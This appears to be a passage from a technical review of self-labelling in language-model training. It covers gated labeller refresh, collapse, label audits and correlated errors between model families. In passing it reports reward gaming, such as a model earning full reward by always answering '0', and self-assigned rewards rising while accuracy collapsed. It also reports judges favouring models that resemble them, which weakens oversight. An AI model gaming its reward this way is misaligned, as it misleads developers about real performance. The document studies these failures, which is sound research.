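A schedule based on the step count can refresh the labeller at a bad moment. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced it with three conditions, or gates. Every five steps the software checks them, and it copies the learner into the labeller only if all three hold:

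- At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
- The learner's mean reward over the last five steps exceeds its level at the last refresh by more than 0.05. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the 0.05 is about two and a half times the random variation they had measured.
- Over the same five steps, the longest response is less than 3.2 times the mean length.

The second gate tightens after each refresh. In the chemistry run, the labeller was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the last of these was 0.844, so the next refresh required more than 0.894, which the learner never reached. The labeller stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, while accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. A reward can't exceed 1, so after any refresh at a reward of 0.95 or above, the labeller is frozen permanently.

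Removing the gates one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Refreshes | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three gates | 3 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| No minimum interval | 12 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| No reward gate | 6 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| No length gate | 4 | 0.792 | 0.771 |

Without the reward gate, the model collapsed at step 218. Removing the length gate allowed one extra refresh of the labeller at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the mean length.

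The length gate relies on an early warning sign of breakdown. In the run with M = 2, the gap between the longest responses and the mean length began to widen about 12 steps before the breakdown. Mean length then jumped from 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88. A high ratio of longest to mean length doesn't prove that a breakdown is coming, because one to three overlong responses among 64 can produce it. Guo and colleagues therefore use the ratio only to delay a refresh.

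The length gate also can't detect a complete breakdown, only one that is starting. Responses in these runs can't exceed 8,192 tokens, so when the mean reaches 6,690, the ratio is at most 1.2 and the gate opens again. Only the reward gate then prevents a refresh.

Another sign is how the divergence between the two copies changes after a refresh. Guo and colleagues regard a brief spike as healthy. If there is no spike and entropy then rises, they take this as a sign that the labeller has copied the learner's faults. The compounding model suggests that the spike occurs because the refresh puts the labeller ahead again. By then the learner has nearly caught up with the old labeller, and the new one has the learner's weights plus the extra context.

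Entropy by itself is harder to interpret. It fell almost to zero when the run with M = 50 collapsed on chemistry, and it rose throughout the moving-average run. High entropy can also reflect useful exploration.

Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds from the 100-step chemistry runs and used them unchanged on three other tasks.

| Task | Best, α = 0.04 | Best, gated | Final, α = 0.04 | Final, gated |
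|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.798 | 0.809 | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Biology | 0.569 | 0.573 | 0.471 | 0.485 |
| Physics | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.660 | 0.703 |
| Tool use | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.481 | 0.536 |

Gated refresh had the highest final score on every task, but its best scores were only 0.002 to 0.011 above those of the moving average. Its main benefit is that the learner's score falls less after its peak, though outside chemistry it still fell a good deal. On biology, the score fell from 0.573 to 0.485, and its final lead over the moving average was less than one question on a 50-question test. A developer with a trusted test set could get most of this benefit from a moving average by stopping training at the right time.

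Both approaches need an answer key, because the reward gate checks the learner's responses against it. Without a key, the developer would have to use a reward that the model assigns itself. In the live-vote experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, that reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a gate based on it could have opened just as the model was getting worse.

### What might explain the conflict

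The difference in tasks is the best-supported explanation for why studies disagree about which labeller works better. Wang and colleagues used the same method throughout, and the moving average scored 2.8 points higher than the frozen labeller on science but 22 points lower on mathematics. Their science questions come from the same collection as those of Guo and colleagues, who also found a small advantage for the moving average at 100 steps. Kim and colleagues found that the frozen labeller did better on mathematics. This fits their finding that shorter reasoning does more harm on varied problems than on a few familiar question types. A labeller that follows the learner would shorten the reasoning further in both cases.

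The comparison also depends on when training stops. On chemistry, the moving average was ahead of the frozen labeller by 0.016 at 100 steps and behind it by 0.012 at 300. Keeping the best checkpoint, as *It Takes Two* does, will favour the moving average more than reporting the last one. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments the moving average was already far behind on mathematics after 50 steps.

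The same α can give a different lag, measured in questions, because studies use different batch sizes. One training step covers 16 questions in Guo et al., 32 in Wang et al. and about 256 in Kim et al. A labeller with α = 0.05 lags by 19 steps on average, which is about 600 questions in Wang et al. and nearly 4,900 in Kim et al. How far the weights move in that time also depends on the learning rate, so a value of α that is safe in one set-up may update the labeller too quickly or too slowly in another.

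The labeller's extra context is a plausible factor, but none of these studies varies both the context and the update schedule. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations, and *It Takes Two* used reasons based on disclosure decisions already in its data. Neither depends on the learner solving the problem first. In the other three studies, the labeller was usually given one of the model's own successful attempts. Even a frozen labeller's input then changes as the learner changes, while an updated labeller changes in both its weights and its input.

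Which tokens receive labels may also matter. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues excluded the reasoning before the answer from the loss. Including it hurt performance in mathematics and science, especially when the labeller changed quickly. This could be one reason a frozen labeller raised their AIME scores but lowered those of Kim and colleagues.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The moving average's 0.016 advantage on chemistry amounts to only three or four test questions, and the frozen labeller had only one run in the 300-step comparison. In the same study, M = 50 scored 0.755 at step 100 of the short experiment but never exceeded 0.744 in the original long one, which differed only in a gentler start to the learning rate. Differences of one or two points are therefore too small to rank the schedules, but the failure of the live labeller and the repeated collapse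 of M = 50 are large enough to count against those schedules.

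## Finding and correcting errors from outside the loop

A learner can agree more and more with its labeller while becoming less accurate. *FuseAlign* (Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports this in speech alignment, the task of finding when each word of a transcript starts and ends in a recording. The learner was trained on labels from Gentle, an older alignment tool. Gentle is not a copy of the learner, but the measurement problem is the same. The learner's error on held-out recordings labelled by Gentle fell throughout training, but its error on recordings annotated by hand was lowest at around 20,000 steps and then rose.

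Vaidya and colleagues explain that the learner first picks up what is consistent in the labels and later begins to fit Gentle's mistakes. Gentle makes the same kinds of mistake on the held-out recordings, so the learner appears to improve when it is tested against Gentle's labels. Testing on held-out data shows whether a learner has memorised particular examples, but not whether it has copied errors that the labeller repeats on new ones.

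The choice of measure also matters. Vaidya and colleagues later tested a 100,000-step run without label correction on AlignBench, a separate set of 73 hand-annotated clips. The average error fell unevenly until 50,000 steps. But the share of words misplaced by more than 300 milliseconds was lowest at 20,000 steps, at 0.45%, and had risen to 0.68% by the end.

Human labels also have limited precision. Three annotators independently marked every word boundary in AlignBench. Any two of them agreed to within 300 milliseconds on 99.5% of boundaries, but to within 10 milliseconds on only 34.4%. The benchmark can therefore reveal large errors but not very small ones.

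### How many labels to check

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong and a developer checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance of meeting at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, assuming the checker recognises every error.

The sample has to be much larger when the errors occur in a rare kind of input, because the labeller handles most of the sampled inputs well.

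| Where the errors are | Share of sampled labels that are wrong (%) | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole pool | 5 | 59 |
| Half the labels in a kind that makes up 2% of the pool | 1 | 299 |
| Half the labels in a kind that makes up 0.5% of the pool | 0.25 | 1,197 |
| The same rare kind, sampled separately | 50 | 5 |

A random sample of 60 would contain an error of the 0.5% kind only about 14% of the time. A developer who already suspects a particular notation can pull out the questions that use it and check five. The errors that take the most checking to find are in kinds of input that nobody has thought to separate.

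Finding wrong labels in a small sample gives only a rough idea of how common they are. If 3 labels in a sample of 60 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

A checked set can also be used to track the learner during training. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to choose a good stopping point. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on that many problems is almost four percentage points, so the set can reveal a collapse but not a two-point decline.

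### Penalising doubtful labels

Since checking takes people's time, some methods screen labels automatically, using how well the model's answers agree. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, have the learner write 16 attempts at each question and change ordinary majority voting in these ways:

- Every distinct answer counts as a possible label, with more weight for the more frequent ones, so a minority answer still earns some reward.
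- If no answer appears at least three times, every attempt gets a score of −1, which makes all of them less likely.
- A frozen copy of the starting model votes on each question once, before training. Questions on which its answers were scattered get smaller updates throughout.

They trained two models on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged the scores on six tests, four in mathematics and two mainly in science.

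| Source of the labels | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Live votes | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Majority votes stored before training | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| True answers | 51.4 | 39.6 |

On the Qwen model, RESTRAIN nearly tied with training on true answers in large part because of one science test, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and training on true answers scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training on true answers and 40.7% for training on stored votes.

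Withholding doubtful labels did little by itself. When Yu, Su and colleagues skipped questions with scattered answers instead of penalising the attempts, performance was about the same as the 42.1% they got with no such rule. The penalty accounted for most of the difference, but it needs careful tuning. Doubling it, or applying it whenever the leading answer had fewer than five votes, lowered accuracy, probably because it then suppressed more correct answers. Weights from the frozen copy's votes worked better than weights recomputed during training, and removing the weights lowered the average to 47.7%.

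Like other safeguards based on agreement, RESTRAIN can't catch a mistake that the model makes confidently, and if the frozen copy was confident too, the model gets a large update from that question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common such mistakes can be. Students collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on the GPQA Diamond science test. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of cases. Discarding every label with less than 80% agreement would have removed 23% of the labels and lowered the error rate only to 48%. The same filter worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was prompted to reason step by step, lowering the error rate from 42% to 28%. Both are 2025 models, and the rates are probably different for current ones.

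### Agreement across phrasings and with a slower copy

*Co-rewarding*, which found that three self-rewarding methods collapsed, also proposes remedies. In one, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question. The learner answers both versions, and its majority answer to each becomes the label for its attempts at the other. If the learner's majority answer is wrong on only one wording, only the other version gets a wrong label, and correct answers to that version are not rewarded even though they are the most common.

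Training with this method was stable on the MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO. The paper suggests this is because MATH questions can be reworded in more varied ways. The collapse may also have a simpler cause, since always answering "0" still earns full reward when both versions of a question get the same answer. Cross-checking also gave only a small gain over ordinary voting on the same enlarged set of questions. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 81.2% on MATH-500 with cross-checking and 80.2% without it.

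The other remedy takes the majority vote from a moving-average labeller, whose α falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 during training. This was stable on both training sets. The accuracy of its labels rose steadily, while the labels of a frozen copy stayed at nearly the same accuracy and those from live votes improved briefly before falling almost to zero. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on DAPO, had these scores:

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
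|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live votes | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Votes of a frozen copy | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Votes of a moving-average copy | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Labels from the moving average gave better results than labels from the frozen copy on all four tests, though by less than a point on AIME. The labels were final answers, unlike the token-by-token labels in most comparisons of update schedules, and small changes in the labeller may not change the outcome of a vote. Training on true answers did much better on every test except GSM8K, which the paper describes as easy enough for a model to do well on without them. A slowly updated copy still comes from the same starting model, so it cannot independently check for a mistake that the model makes however a question is phrased.

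### A labeller from another model family

A model from another developer should have different blind spots, but how different has to be measured. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected if their errors were independent, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

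The agreement measure κ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, but single answers are enough to show the idea. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, with independent errors, agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. A model and an exact copy that always give the same answer have a κ of 1.

Across 130 models with public weights, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 71 models tested on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. After adjusting for accuracy, this rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same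 company. One Google model and one from Writer, which has no publicly stated connection to Google, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that some of this agreement depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general. This helps explain the overlap, but the second model is just as likely to miss an error caused by a tempting wrong option as one caused by shared training.

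Using many models doesn't remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A model from another family is still better than a copy at finding a learner's errors. Suppose a learner answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and a model from another family has about the same accuracy. Suppose the second model is also wrong on 100 of the learner's 200 mistakes, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 of those, matching the 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured. It then disagrees with the learner on 140 of the 200 mistakes. If it also disagrees on 110 of the 800 right answers, the learner is wrong on 140 of the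 250 disputed answers and 60 of the 750 agreed ones.

The second model can't settle the disputes, but it can direct human checks to where they find most. An audit should also sample the agreed answers, because otherwise nobody will find the other 60. If a person checks 50 from each group and finds 28 and 4 mistakes, the estimated error rate is

0.25 × 28/50 + 0.75 × 4/50 = 20%

Each group's error rate counts in proportion to the group's size, so the extra checks on disputed answers don't bias the estimate.

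Differences between the models also help when the second model supplies the labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task, across 12 pairings and 15 language tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points from 75.1%, compared with 11.2 points for training on true labels. The learners gained more where their mistakes differed more from the labeller's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two). This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that they couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

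A model from another family may also have its own bias. When judging free-text answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of those from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

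### Correcting the labels

Vaidya and colleagues corrected Gentle's labels during training. From step 20,000 they saved a moving average of the learner's weights every 10,000 steps, and used the three latest snapshots as extra labellers. If all three placed a word boundary within 50 milliseconds of Gentle's, the software kept Gentle's label. Otherwise, if the three were within 20 milliseconds of one another, it used their median. If they were further apart, it left the boundary out of the loss.

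With correction, 0.38% of words in AlignBench were misplaced by more than 300 milliseconds at the end of training, compared with 0.68% without it. That is roughly 31 errors versus 55 out of 8,072 words, so the evidence for a benefit is fairly good but rests on few cases.

The snapshots work because they come from a learner that hasn't yet fitted many of Gentle's mistakes. They can't correct a mistake that the learner picked up early, and if all three share an error, they will overwrite a correct label. Vaidya and colleagues also needed human labels, since they used their hand-annotated recordings to choose the starting step and the thresholds. The method will probably work less well when the labeller is a frozen copy of the learner, because the learner then starts with the labeller's systematic errors.

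Verified answers and human labels don't have this limitation, but people can check only a small part of a large pool. In a pool of 10,000 labels with 5% wrong, an audit of 60 will find about three of the 500 errors. If those errors have something in common, the developer can search the pool for similar inputs and have people or a program relabel all of them. The developer should then audit a fresh random sample, because the errors that guided the correction are no longer a fair test of it.

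The developer can edit stored labels one by one, but has to correct a frozen judge by overriding it with a rule, giving it extra context or replacing it. Corrections also need to come early, because a reward can't bring back an answer that the learner no longer gives. At that point, the developer has to give the learner a worked solution to imitate or restart from an earlier checkpoint.

An answer key tests only the final answer, so it won't show that the learner has stopped rechecking its work or has picked up a preference from the labeller.

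### Labels that depend on values

Many labelling questions have no answer key, such as which of two replies is kinder or whether a request is too risky to answer. An audit can still compare the labeller with several people who judge the same cases independently. How much those people agree with one another limits what the audit can detect, as with the annotators of AlignBench. If they split six to four on a case, a labeller that gives only the majority's answer will agree with the majority but teach the learner that the question is settled. An audit should therefore compare the labeller's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer, not only with the majority's choice.

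People can also check labels against a written rule, which shows whether the labeller applied the rule but not whether the rule is good. Software can test whether a label changes when nothing relevant has changed, for example after swapping the order of two replies, though a labeller can pass these tests and still be consistently unfair. Ding found that part of GPT-4.1's apparent confidence on GPQA came from the position of the options, which such a test would reveal.

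There is little direct evidence on how models share errors of this kind. In the closest experiment, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and subtracted their own ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This suggests that models from different companies depart from human judgement in similar ways, but the figure probably overstates their shared bias. The researchers call their ratings subjective, and if a human rating is unusual, every model appears to err in the same direction on that pair.

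Agreement between copies is weak evidence for any label, and the 1,000 questions show why. Before any comparison, the odds that one of the learner's answers is right are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Agreement from another model multiplies these odds by

(chance that it agrees with a right answer) / (chance that it agrees with a wrong answer)

The model from another family agrees with 690 of the learner's 800 right answers and 60 of its 200 wrong ones. It is therefore about 2.9 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, and its agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 92%. A frozen copy that makes the same mistakes as the learner is equally likely to agree with right and wrong answers, so the probability stays at 80% however many such copies agree.

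Nobody can calculate this factor for value-laden labels until people have judged a sample of the cases. If two copies of the model agree that a reply is considerate, their agreement shows that the labeller is consistent, but not whether people would call the reply considerate.
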